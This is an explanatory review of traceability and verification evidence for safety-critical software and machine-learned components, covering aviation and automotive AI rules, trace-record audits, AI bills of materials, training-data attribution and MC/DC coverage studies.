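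EASA is writing rules in parallel. It published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to its paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes it as a generic framework, which a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also proposed a new edition of its concept paper that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and advanced automation, according to the notice that opened the consultation (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in August 2026.

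ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. It covers safety requirements for the AI function, the quality and completeness of data, architectural measures against failures, and testing. The developer then combines the evidence in an assurance argument about the component as a whole, so requirements do not have to be traced to individual weights.

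### One brake, link by link

AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, sets out how to build such an argument. It has six stages: defining the component's role and its safety requirements, turning these into requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the system. Each stage produces evidence and has a template for the corresponding part of the safety case. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS for their pedestrian brake, so their published documents show the evidence for each link.

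| Link | Type | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed and braking threshold → detection range | Exact | Arithmetic: at 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in four seconds, and the detector has to work up to 80 metres |
| Braking requirement → 93% accuracy and 7% miss rate | Judgement | A decision that these rates make the whole car safe enough |
| Detector requirements → data requirements | Judgement | Crosses in a matrix, each recording an expert's opinion |
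| Data requirements → image format | Exact | A program can check that every image is 752 by 480 pixels |
| Data requirements → representative images | Statistical and judgement | Counts of examples, and a decision about which differences matter |
| Data sets → weights | Exact | A record of the data, code and settings behind each file |
| Detector requirements → weights | Statistical | Error rates on test images |
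| Weights → running code | Exact, or within a known margin | Comparison of outputs before and after conversion |
| Plausibility rules → code | Exact | Ordinary tracing, for example for the rule against pedestrians in mid-air |
| Test results → claim about the car | Statistical and judgement | Simulated driving, and a decision that the tests cover the operating domain |

The exact links concern distances, file formats, versions and hand-written code. The brake's safety depends mainly on the other links. For instance, a program can confirm which images produced the weights, but a person has to judge whether those images represent a rural road well enough.

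The 7% limit has the same weakness as the miss rate for aircraft signs. If the misses cluster on particular pedestrians, such as those in dark clothing, the detector could meet the limit and still repeatedly miss the same person.

The checks around the detector can prevent unnecessary braking, but they can't make the car brake for someone the detector has missed. The design relies on the driver to brake in that case.

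### A conventional safety net around the network

Some developers can surround a network with ordinary software that corrects all its known errors. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built such a system for aircraft collision avoidance. The original design is a table that lists the best advice, such as "turn left", for each combination of distance, direction and other values. Even a heavily reduced version of one such table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory.

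The team trained small networks to reproduce simplified, open-source versions of these tables. It then ran the networks on every entry and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the system first checks the stored corrections for the current situation and uses the network only if there is no match. The networks got at least 97% of the entries right. Together with the corrections, they took up almost a thousand times less space than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times less than the one for vertical manoeuvres.

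The guarantee works because every entry in the table acts as a low-level requirement and the developers can test them all, so nobody needs to know what the individual weights do. The team used the same data for training and testing, contrary to EASA's usual rule. They argued that the network has to memorise a finite table, so there are no unseen examples for it to fail on.

An aircraft can approach at any angle, however, while the table for the horizontal system has only 41 values for each of two angles, about nine degrees apart. The team proved that the combined system gives the right advice at the listed points, but that proof alone does not cover the points between them. An earlier study of the same idea verified whole regions, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues note that the full collision-avoidance systems have up to 10,000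 times more states than their simplified versions.

The pedestrian brake could not use this method. Even in 256 shades of grey, a camera of its resolution can produce about 10^869,000 different images. Nobody has a table of correct answers for them, which is why the brake uses a trained network. This kind of safety net therefore suits networks that compress a known function. A network that interprets camera images needs another form of containment, such as the pilots who back up Pai's sign detector.

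### Whether data lineage can replace design traceability

For networks without a complete specification, the record of where the data and weights came from is the most exact evidence available. Opinions differ on how much it can replace. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes ED-324 as a shift from tracing code to tracing the lineage of data and models, and from deterministic functions to statistical limits on performance.

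The case for this substitution is that data and training are the design of a learned component. EASA similarly says that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. If the system requirements determine the operating domain, the operating domain determines the data requirements, and every image meets the data requirements, the weights can be traced to the system requirements. Tests on independent data then show whether the trained component performs well enough. On this view, explaining the purpose of each weight is as unnecessary as explaining the purpose of each transistor in a processor.

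The comparison with transistors is weak, because a chip's designers can say what its circuits do. Lineage records what went into the weights but doesn't explain the network's behavior. Borg and colleagues limited their braking system to clear daylight. Suppose every pedestrian in the training images therefore casts a shadow, and the network learns to rely on shadows. The lineage would still be complete, and every image would meet the daylight requirement. In ordinary code, a condition such as "only if there is a shadow" would be a visible line, and a reviewer could ask which requirement it came from. With a network, the team would discover the condition only if it thought to test pedestrians without shadows.

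Zietsman also doubts that aviation's tracing requirements can carry over to AI systems and proposes applying them only to the documents that govern those systems, for which the paper promotes a framework. Christensen and colleagues object to relying on tests for the rest of the argument, because no finite test set can certify every possible input. The level C limit in the draft standard suggests that the drafters do not yet consider lineage and testing equal to a full design trace, although later editions could raise the limit.

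The two kinds of record also differ in how much they help after a change. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can often limit the new tests to the functions that use it. If a supplier reports wrong labels in 200 training images, good lineage records will let the team identify within minutes every set of weights that depended on those images, but not which detections the wrong labels affected. The team therefore has no comparable basis for skipping any of the detector's tests.

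## Audits of trace and dependency records

Lineage records and trace matrices help only if developers fill them in. Auditors compared real records with the rules and found that almost all the records had gaps.

### Ten submissions to the US medical device regulator

In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (2013), Mäder, Jones and colleagues examined the traceability information in ten submissions that manufacturers prepared for the FDA. They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for the FDA to evaluate the products' safety promptly.

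According to Cleland-Huang and colleagues, all the manufacturers had made some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Whole trace paths and individual links were missing, and other links were redundant. Some links had the wrong level of detail. For instance, a manufacturer might link a chapter of requirements to a folder of 400 tests. The matrix would have no empty cells, but a reviewer could not tell which test covered a particular alarm.

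Suppliers in shipping and energy have had similar trouble. Nejati told the same seminar that the link between safety requirements and software design often lacks the detail certifiers need for an inspection. Suppliers then have to repair the records, which can be very expensive and may not work well.

Ten submissions are too few to estimate how common each problem is across the industry. A gap in a submission also doesn't prove that the manufacturer skipped the work, but the submission is the only evidence the reviewer has.

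### Seven projects in four industries

In 2014, Rempel, Mäder and two colleagues partly automated this kind of audit. They modelled the types of document each guideline requires and the links it prescribes between them, then compared the model with each project's records. They audited seven projects from the automotive, aviation, medical and space industries, and none fully conformed to its guidelines.

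Rempel's thesis gives detailed results for four of the seven. The table compares them with DO-178B, the older aviation guidelines. In Rempel's model, DO-178B requires eight types of connection, of which three are direct links and five are longer paths.

| Project | Items | Links recorded | Types of connection missing | Connections missing as a result | Other connections missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
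| TOPCASED-SAM (modelling tool) | 1,193 | 250 | 7 of 8 | 3,480 | 8 |
| TOPCASED-REQ (requirements tool) | 717 | 56 | 7 of 8 | 2,115 | 0 |
| GeneAuto (code generator) | 537 | 209 | 7 of 8 | 1,383 | 167 |
| RAMI (network software for Linux) | 443 | 553 | 7 of 8 | 1,377 | 74 |

A few omissions could account for most of these high totals. A path consists of several links, so a project that never recorded two of the three direct links could lose all five longer paths as well. The totals also grow with the size of the project. In every project, the last two columns add up to between 2.9 and 3.3 missing connections per item, even though RAMI had recorded almost ten times as many links as TOPCASED-REQ.

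The number of missing connections also depends on which standard is applied. Under ISO 26262, the standard for cars, TOPCASED-SAM lacked only two of four types of connection, which accounted for 1,268 missing connections. That is about a third of the number found missing from the same records under DO-178B.

Rempel treats a missing type of link differently from a single missing link. If a project has no links at all between high-level and low-level requirements, the team probably skipped the activity. If one requirement out of hundreds has no link, somebody probably overlooked it. A skipped activity takes much more effort to fix than an overlooked link. GeneAuto's 167 other missing links fall into the second group, because the team had recorded some links of that type.

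The tool found no wrong links in any project, but it checks only whether links join the right types of item.

These projects may not represent the software in aircraft or cars. Rempel chose projects that aimed to comply with safety guidelines, but three make engineering tools and the fourth makes network software. Rempel also had no access to RAMI's test cases, so some connections the tool counted as missing may exist.

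### Seventeen projects judged by their own goals

Another study in Rempel's thesis compared projects with what their own staff wanted to do. This avoids the objection, which a developer might raise, that these gaps reflect the rules more than the projects.

Rempel ranked 85 companies by suitability and approached the most suitable. Staff on 17 projects agreed to interviews of three to six hours each. They described who used trace links on a typical project and why, and Rempel worked out which types of link those uses required. For example, if testers wanted to know which tests to repeat after a requirement changed, the project needed links between requirements and tests.

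All 17 projects lacked at least one type of link that they needed. The median number of missing types was three, and the total across the projects was 67. An insurance project had the fewest, with one, and a finance project had the most, with eight. The only avionics project lacked two. In every case, the missing links ruled out some activity essential to the project.

Every project had all the required types of document, such as requirements, designs and tests, but the teams had not connected them. Only two projects kept types of link that they did not need.

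Most of the 17 projects produced business software, so the study is weak evidence of how often safety-critical projects have such gaps. It may also understate the problem. The companies did not let Rempel see their documents, so the results depend on what people said in interviews. A type of link counted as present if the team used it at all, even if most individual links were missing.

### Why certifiers accept incomplete records

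Cleland-Huang, who took part in both audits, partly blames the rules. In a talk at the 2015 seminar, she argued that certifiers prescribe paths between almost every pair of document types but give only weak reasons for them. Developers often don't understand why they need so many links, so they deliver only some of them. Certifiers tend to accept this, which encourages developers to do the same next time.

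Cleland-Huang also described practical causes. Many teams see the links as a burden and add them late, mainly to satisfy the regulator. Their tools require them to create links by hand and flag a link as suspect whenever the item at either end changes, so somebody has to check it again. Regan, another speaker, added that medical device companies are often very small and have little experience of tracing. They also have to follow several standards with different tracing requirements.

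She proposed concentrating on the links between hazards, safety claims and the evidence for those claims. This would bring tracing closer to a safety case and give each link an obvious purpose. She also wanted tools to record links during normal work, for example by having developers tag each code change with the request that prompted it.

A shorter list of links would probably help, but Rempel's 17 projects suggest that it wouldn't be enough, since they had gaps even when the list contained only links that their own staff wanted. A shorter list could also leave out a link whose importance nobody has recognised, such as the one from the camera software to the training data in the simplified brake.

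Cleland-Huang's account of what certifiers accept is based on the audits and on conversations with practitioners, not on a count of approvals. It therefore can't show how often certifiers overlook gaps or how serious those gaps are.

People who work on safety-critical systems see missing links as a sign of a safety risk. Rempel sent a questionnaire to 51 project members and certifiers, and 17 suitable people completed it. They had 15 years of professional experience on average, and six had certified a project. They rated whether different findings indicated a safety risk, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.41 for missing types of link or path, 1.18 for incomplete ones, and 0.12, close to neutral, for wrong types.

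The low rating for wrong types is surprising, because wrong links can mislead engineers. In a separate survey, 13 traceability experts rated wrong types of link (4.0 out of 5) nearly as important as missing ones (4.4). That survey asked about importance in general rather than about safety, which may explain some of the difference. Both surveys measured opinions rather than accidents or faults.

### Whether missing links do harm

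The best evidence that trace links are useful comes from a controlled experiment in Mäder and Egyed's *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015). In it, 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks from two existing programs, a project-planning tool and a healthcare application, with trace links for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend on how well they understood the problem rather than on their programming skills.

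With links, people worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. Suppose someone without links takes an hour on each of ten tasks and gets four right. At these average rates, someone with links would take about 46 minutes on each and get six right, which is nearly twice as many correct solutions per hour.

Participants did the same kinds of task with and without links, so the difference is good evidence that the links themselves helped. But they worked on other people's software, and developers who know a program well may need the links less while they remain on the project. The experiment compared having links with having none, so it can't show how much harm one missing link does in an otherwise complete matrix. It also didn't test the effect of incorrect links.

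Cleland-Huang and colleagues summarise a follow-up study by Rempel and Mäder of medium-sized and large open-source projects. For each component, Rempel and Mäder measured how far the existing links supported a particular development activity, and compared this with the number of defects. They found that traceability had a significant effect on the defect rate, and concluded that it improves software quality.

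This study used real defects, but nobody assigned links to components at random. Careful teams may both record more links and make fewer mistakes, so the links may not be what prevented the defects. The experiment makes a causal effect more plausible, since links did help people there. Together, the two studies support the claim that links help programmers change ordinary code correctly. They don't measure how many accidents the links prevent, because most defects never endanger anyone.

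### What developers publish about AI systems

*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) scored 519 public FDA summaries of medical devices that use AI against FUTURE-AI, a framework for trustworthy AI in healthcare whose principles include fairness, robustness, explainability and traceability. Robustness was by far the most commonly reported principle. Fewer than 10% of the summaries documented traceability.

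This figure is not directly comparable with the 2013 audit. Mäder and colleagues looked at material that manufacturers had prepared for the regulator, while the 2026 study had only the public summaries. The 90% could therefore include manufacturers with excellent unpublished records. FUTURE-AI also uses "traceability" more broadly, to include documenting and monitoring an AI tool throughout its life.

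The public summary still matters to people who have no other source of information. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner and wants to know whether an AI tool will work with the new images. If the summary doesn't list which scanners produced the training data, the hospital can't tell whether the tool's test results still apply, and has to ask the manufacturer or run its own tests.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the developers of large AI models on how much they disclose, so a low score can mean that a developer keeps poor records or that it keeps good ones secret. Either way, another company that builds on the developer's model can't find out what its own evidence depends on.

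Many AI systems also depend on models that somebody else trained. A developer may download a model, train it further on new data (known as fine-tuning) and publish the result, which others may fine-tune again. Developers on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models, can name the parent model in a new model's description. If every developer in the chain does so, a user can trace the model back to the original.

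If one developer leaves a model's parent out of the record, none of the models derived from it can be traced past that gap. Suppose researchers find that a popular model reacts to a hidden trigger phrase. Companies that use its direct descendants can look up the parent and test for the problem, but a company that uses a fourth-generation model with one parent missing from its recorded ancestry has no reason to think the warning applies.

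### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, usually with their suppliers, versions and licences. If somebody finds a security flaw in one version of a component, users can search their bills to see whether they are affected. An AI bill of materials also covers models and data. The two main formats for software bills, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for them.

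For the pedestrian brake described earlier, a detailed bill could record a good deal, but it would not amount to a safety argument:

| Part of the brake | What a bill can record | What somebody would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Name, version, type of model and a digital fingerprint of the file | Why these weights should meet the 7% limit on missed pedestrians |
| Training data | Name, source, licence and a description | Whether the images represent the roads where the car will drive |
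| Runtime software | Every library and its version | Which test results a new version would make stale |
| Camera software | Version, if the bill covers the whole car | That the camera's images must look like the training images |
| Test results | Performance figures | Which camera software and conditions the figures apply to |

A bill of materials lists an AI system's parts, but a safety claim also depends on how those parts affect one another. Bill-of-materials formats let developers record some relationships, such as which data they used to train a model, but only those they know about.

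The scope of a bill of materials can also hide a dependency. If the detector's supplier writes a bill only for the detector, the camera software won't appear in it. If a product sends data to a model on another company's servers, the bill can list the model's name, but that company may be able to change the model without changing the name.

A bill of materials is most useful for exact questions, such as which products used a data set that a supplier has withdrawn. Without complete bills, staff would have to search old files and ask colleagues, some of whom may have left. If the test software records the fingerprint of the weights file it loads, anyone can check which weights it used and catch a test report that names the wrong version.

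### Recovering links between documents

Even a complete record becomes outdated unless someone maintains it. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), Rahimi and Cleland-Huang point out that changes to code, designs and requirements can invalidate existing links and require new ones. They warn that outdated links invalidate the safety cases that rely on them.

Software can suggest replacements by comparing the words in different documents. A simple method gives each word a weight:

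weight = number of times the word occurs in the document × ln(*N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the total number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more. In a project with 1,000 documents, a word that occurs in 500 of them, such as "car", has a weight of 0.69 per use, while a word that occurs in 20, such as "radar", has a weight of 3.91 per use.

To compare two documents, the program multiplies each shared word's weight in one document by its weight in the other, adds up the results and adjusts for the documents' length. If a requirement and a piece of code each mention "radar" once, that match counts about 32 times as much as a match on "car". The program then ranks the pairs, and an engineer checks those at the top.

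*Traceability in the Wild* (2018) used machine learning to add missing links to the existing records of open-source projects. In every project, more than 89% of the links its classifier added were correct. However, the classifier found only half of the missing links. At those rates, in a project with 1,000 missing links, it would add about 500 correct links and 60 wrong ones, and about 500 would still be missing.

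The value of the 560 suggestions depends on whether an engineer checks them. Checking gives the project 500 good links for a modest amount of work. Without it, the project also gains 60 wrong links, which may be harder to notice than the gaps they filled. Rayadurgam, one of the organisers of the 2015 seminar, made a related point there that automation is of little help when people still have to analyse the output by hand.

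Updating old links can be easier than searching for new ones. Rahimi described a tool, Trace Link Evolver, that compares two versions of a program, looks for common kinds of change, and updates the links based on what it finds. In tests that included part of the Cassandra database system, its links were significantly more accurate than those from text comparison alone.

Text comparison works only when documents describe related things in similar words. The release note for the camera update might contain the phrase "improved tone mapping in low light", while the data specification contains "sample format" and "pedestrian distance". The two share almost no words, so the program would rank the pair near the bottom even though the dependency is important. The method also can't trace a requirement to individual weights, because weights contain no words.

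### Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

When records don't show which model another was fine-tuned from, a program can sometimes identify the likely parent by comparing weights. Fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so a model usually remains much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model of the same design. Comparing weights doesn't work if a developer trained a new network from scratch on another model's answers. The new network may have inherited the other model's mistakes, but its weights need not resemble that model's.

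A harder task is to find out which training examples caused a particular behaviour. This is called training-data attribution. In principle, the effect of one image has an exact definition:

effect of an image = error after training without it − error after training with it

If the detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, the team could remove one training image, retrain the network and see whether the error changes. But at an hour per training run, testing each of 100,000 images would take more than 11 years. Networks also vary with their random starting weights, so the team would need to repeat each run several times to separate the image's effect from chance.

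Researchers therefore use approximations. One of the best known, the influence function, estimates how far the weights would move if an image were removed, without retraining:

effect ≈ (1/*n*) · *g*ₜ · *H*⁻¹ · *g*ᵢ

Here *n* is the number of training images. The vector *g*ₜ describes how the error on the test image changes as each weight changes, and *g*ᵢ describes the same for the training image. *H* describes how sharply the average training error curves around the current weights.

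The influence function approximation is very good for simple models. For example, if a "model" predicts the average of 100 numbers, the average is 50, and one of the numbers is 149, then removing that number lowers the average by exactly 1, to 49. The influence function gives a fall of 0.99, an error of only 1%.

The formula is much harder to apply to neural networks. For a network with a million weights, *H* has a trillion entries, so researchers have to simplify it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a single lowest point, but a real network can end up at many different points. Researchers test an estimate by retraining the network on random subsets of the data and comparing the actual changes with the predicted ones.

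Adding up the effects of single images can also give the wrong answer for a group. Suppose the training data contain two nearly identical images with the same wrong label. Removing only one may change nothing, because the network can still learn the same mistake from the other. An attribution method that scores images one at a time could therefore estimate that neither has an effect, although removing both would correct the error. A team that learns of 200 wrong labels can use such estimates to decide where to look first, but not to justify skipping the other tests.

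Attribution also covers only the training data. After the camera update, it could help explain why the detector handles the brighter images badly, but only once somebody has tested the detector on them.

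## Experiments on coverage criteria for ordinary code

Recovering a missing link improves a project's records, but it doesn't show how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. For ordinary code, engineers measure this with coverage criteria, which specify what the tests must exercise and how much of it. Researchers have studied which gaps these criteria reveal and whether tests that meet them find more faults.

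### What each criterion can reveal

Requirements coverage checks the links between requirements and tests, while structural coverage checks those between tests and code. As Hayhurst and colleagues use the terms, a condition is a true-or-false expression without an "and" or an "or", and a decision consists of one or more conditions.

| Criterion | What the tests must do | Gap it can expose |
|---|---|---|
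| Requirements coverage | Include a test for every written requirement | A requirement without a test |
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | Code that no test reaches |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | An outcome that no test produces, such as the case where an "if" does not apply |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own | A condition whose effect no test demonstrates |
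| Multiple-condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions | A combination that no test tries |

The decision "A or B" shows how the criteria differ. Two tests, one with only A true and one with both conditions false, achieve decision coverage, but they would also pass if the programmer had left out B. Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, exercise each condition, but they would also pass if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or". MC/DC requires three tests: one with only A true, one with only B true, and one with both false.

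Multiple-condition coverage is the most thorough of these criteria, but the number of tests doubles with each extra input. A decision with 36 inputs would need almost 69 billion tests, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests per second. MC/DC generally needs at least one more test than there are inputs, so 37 could be enough. Decisions this large are rare. In data from five avionics units that Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce, 81% of about 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition, and two had 36 or more.

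### Four tests for one braking decision

Suppose a car should brake if its radar (A) or its camera (B) detects an obstacle and its speed is no more than 70 km/h (C). The code is "(A or B) and C". There are eight combinations, but four tests satisfy MC/DC:

| Test | Radar detects (A) | Camera detects (B) | 70 km/h or less (C) | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |
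| FFT | False | False | True | No |
| FTT | False | True | True | Yes |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |

TFT and FFT differ only in A and give different outcomes, so A independently affects the outcome. FTT and FFT show the same for B, and TFT and TFF show the same for C.

A mistake could still go unnoticed in the four untested combinations. If the programmer had typed "either A or B, but not both", all four tests would pass, yet the car would not brake when both sensors detected the obstacle. Some mistakes would be caught only by certain choices of tests. If the programmer had misplaced the brackets and written "A or (B and C)", the car would brake at any speed when the radar detected something. TFF would expose this error, but a team could replace it with FTF, which also shows the effect of C, and every test would pass. The tests would satisfy MC/DC for both the correct and the incorrect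 code, so the coverage report would not reveal the error.

In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen worked through simple coding mistakes and found that tests meeting MC/DC are likely to catch a single wrong operator or a single wrong condition, with a few exceptions. They found no clear pattern for misplaced brackets.

### What MC/DC found in a satellite's software

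Many aviation developers doubt that MC/DC is worth its cost. In a 1999 industry survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite, 74% of respondents called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Companies seldom publish their test results, so there was little evidence either way. *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) reports tests of the roughly 6,000 lines of C that control the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA.

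Dupuy and Leveson began with functional tests based on the specification and run in a simulator. These tests found several errors, including a threshold that was 1,000 times too large. They then measured modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) and added tests for the code that the functional tests had not fully covered. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time.

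Most of the uncovered code dealt with errors, such as faulty sensor readings. The second step found several problems that the functional tests had missed:

- After a test selected an invalid magnetometer value, the program used a memory address that nobody had set, and crashed.
- If one sun sensor reported an error, the software discarded the data from all of them. This was reasonable for a brief interruption, but not for the permanent failure of one sensor.
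- After the solar paddles opened, the software still used the figures for a satellite with closed paddles.

The paddle error came from an incomplete change. An early version of the software stored the state of the paddles as 0 for closed and 1 for open. The developers later monitored the four paddles separately, with one bit for each, so the value for "all open" became 15. They missed some of the checks that depended on how the state was stored, and those checks still compared the value with 1. As a result, the controller chose the wrong figures for the satellite's mass distribution. The two sets of figures were similar enough for the functional tests to look normal, but the coverage analysis showed that one branch had never run.

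The analysis also showed that the specification omitted checks the programmers had added for sensor errors, clock jumps and implausible voltages. The team found a function that nothing called and decided that the software did not need it.

This is good evidence that examining uncovered code can reveal important problems. The evidence that MC/DC is better than decision coverage is weaker. Only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition, and for the rest the two criteria are the same. Dupuy and Leveson found one problem that only MC/DC would have caught, but that problem would have caused no damage. Decision coverage would also have caught the paddle error, although they point out that this was only because the expression happened to contain "or" rather than "and". They had no comparison group that spent the same time on more functional tests, so we can't tell from the study whether those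 tests would have worked as well.

### How the structure of a program changes the result

A programmer can write the same braking rule in two steps:

```
detected = A or B
brake = detected and C
```

MC/DC now applies to each line separately, and the tests TFF, FTF, FFT and TTT satisfy it. In the first two tests, however, the car is going too fast to brake, so the result is the same whatever the sensors detect. If the requirement was that both sensors must detect the obstacle, and the programmer typed "or" by mistake, all four tests would still pass. Any set of tests that satisfies MC/DC for the one-line version would expose the mistake.

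Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, measured this effect on four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins. They produced two versions of each system that behaved identically, one with many simple steps and one with fewer, more complex expressions. For each version, they used a program to generate tests that reached all the achievable MC/DC, then ran the tests on copies of the software that each contained one small artificial fault. They used between 912 and 8,145 faults per system. The figures below are medians over 100 sets of tests for each version.

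| System | Tests needed: simple / complex version | Faults found: simple / complex version | MC/DC reached on the complex version by the simple version's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager 1 | 27 / 450 | 1.5% / 67.8% | 13.1% |
| Display manager 2 | 69 / 250 | 85.0% / 88.8% | 53.3% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 68 / 334 | 51.2% / 85.6% | 32.0% |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 28 / 63 | 61.0% / 74.9% | 67.7% |

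For the first display manager, a developer could have reported full coverage with tests that missed more than 98% of the faults. Some of the improvement with the complex version may come from having more tests. This would not reassure a regulator, because both sets of tests would count as complete.

These results apply when testers check only the system's outputs. When Gay and colleagues also checked every internal variable, the tests for the simple versions found slightly more faults, because those versions store more intermediate results that can reveal an error. But testers would have to specify the correct values of 576 variables in the first display manager, instead of seven outputs, which Gay and colleagues consider too expensive in practice. They recommend measuring MC/DC on a version with complex expressions, even if the aircraft runs the simple one.

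The definition of a decision can create a similar loophole. According to *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024), some people argue that a decision exists only where the program branches. Under that definition, neither line of the two-step brake rule contains a decision, and a later "if brake" would need only two tests. Hayhurst and Veerhusen reject this definition and apply MC/DC to every logical expression.

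A newer criterion, observable MC/DC, requires each condition's effect to reach something the test checks. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) reports that the criterion is harder to satisfy but depends less on how the programmer structured the code.

### Coverage and test quality when the number of tests is fixed

Larger sets of tests usually cover more code and find more faults, so coverage might look useful only because it reflects the number of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined this with five large Java programs. They made 31,000 sets by drawing at random from the developers' tests, with 1,000 sets of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on), and measured how many artificial faults each set detected.

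The researchers ranked the sets of tests by coverage and by faults detected, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. When the researchers ignored the number of tests, the correlations were between 0.79 and 0.95. When they compared only sets of the same size, the correlations always fell, usually to a moderate level. They were mostly low when the researchers counted only faults in code that the tests had run. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. The type of coverage made little difference.

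Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that DO-178B's MC/DC requirement might therefore raise costs without necessarily improving quality. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because they measured a related criterion instead of MC/DC, and their test sets rarely reached very high coverage, while level A software has to reach 100%. Some earlier studies found that coverage became informative only at very high levels. Inozemtseva and Holmes replied that this is useless to most developers, but developers of critical aircraft software have to reach those levels.

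Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this kind of experiment, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). It argues that developers write tests to exercise some behaviour, and the number of tests follows from that rather than being a goal in itself. Because coverage and the number of tests rise together, holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with the faults found.

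Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults from Java programs and built test sets one test at a time. With the same number of tests, sets chosen to increase coverage were more likely to detect the fault than sets chosen at random. But when they started with tests that detected a fault and kept only enough of them to preserve coverage, the smaller sets often missed it. Coverage was therefore useful for choosing the next test, but not for deciding whether there were enough tests.

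Evidence from released software also gives little support for using coverage as a score. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises a study by Kochhar and colleagues of 100 open-source Java projects, which found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs after release. Popularity could confound this comparison, since a popular project may have both better tests and more users to report bugs.

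### A replication with tests written by AI

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) revisited the question with tests written by language models. Eleven models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, received the code of 318 Java methods that had once contained real bugs and wrote a total of 101,123 tests. Each model wrote tests for both the buggy and the corrected versions, and a bug counted as found if a test failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one.

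When the models worked from correct code, those whose tests covered more branches also found more bugs. The correlation was 0.86, and it stayed the same when the researchers compared sets of ten tests. The comparison between models has only 13 data points, and two of the models supplied two points each because they ran in two modes. Among sets of tests from the same model, the correlations were typically below 0.2. Judging one team's tests, as an auditor must, is more like comparing sets from the same model, where coverage is much less informative.

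When the models worked from buggy code, coverage was a weak guide in every comparison. One method was supposed to treat two pieces of text with the same characters as equal, even if the program stored them in different formats, but the buggy version treated them as different. A model that read this version wrote a test requiring the wrong answer, so the test covered the faulty code and passed. Aviation guidance warns of the same problem when people write tests from code. Newer models may be better at working out what the code was supposed to do, but a coverage figure would not show whether they had done so correctly.

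### Finding unexplained code and scoring tests

Coverage is a sound way to find code that needs an explanation. If no test has run a line, the tests provide no direct evidence about what it does. Engineers then have to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code is dead or deactivated. The useful discoveries on HETE-2 came from this kind of investigation.

Coverage is much weaker as a score of test quality, because a test can run a line without checking the result properly. Inozemtseva and Holmes similarly consider coverage useful for finding parts of a program that need more testing, and low coverage a possible warning sign, but they don't regard high coverage as proof of good tests.

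A coverage target can make the score even less reliable. Developers who need 100% coverage have a reason to split complex decisions into simple ones, which reduces the number of tests they have to write. In a safety case, coverage can support the claim that engineers have investigated all the code their tests did not reach. The claim that the tests would find most faults needs other evidence, such as the proportion of deliberately inserted faults that the tests detect.

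### Requirements that nobody wrote and nobody coded

Critics of structural coverage can point out that it only measures code that exists:

| | Somebody wrote the code | Nobody wrote the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody wrote the requirement** | Tests can compare the code with the requirement | A test based on the requirement fails |
| **Nobody wrote the requirement** | Structural coverage can expose the code if the tests miss it | Neither kind of coverage reveals the omission |

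Coverage analysis exposed the missing requirement for old radar readings in the hypothetical brake controller only because a programmer had written a check for them. Without that check, the coverage figure would have been higher, and the car would have acted on old readings. Coverage analysis showed in the same way that the HETE-2 specification lacked a voltage check.

Supporters of coverage can fairly reply that it is meant to complement tests based on requirements, and that finding missing requirements is a job for hazard analysis and review. But this leaves a serious risk uncovered. In the aviation record that Rushby described, the serious incidents involving software came from faulty requirements, not from code that failed to meet them. The record alone doesn't show whether MC/DC and similar checks kept coding errors out of aircraft or whether such errors were never the main danger.

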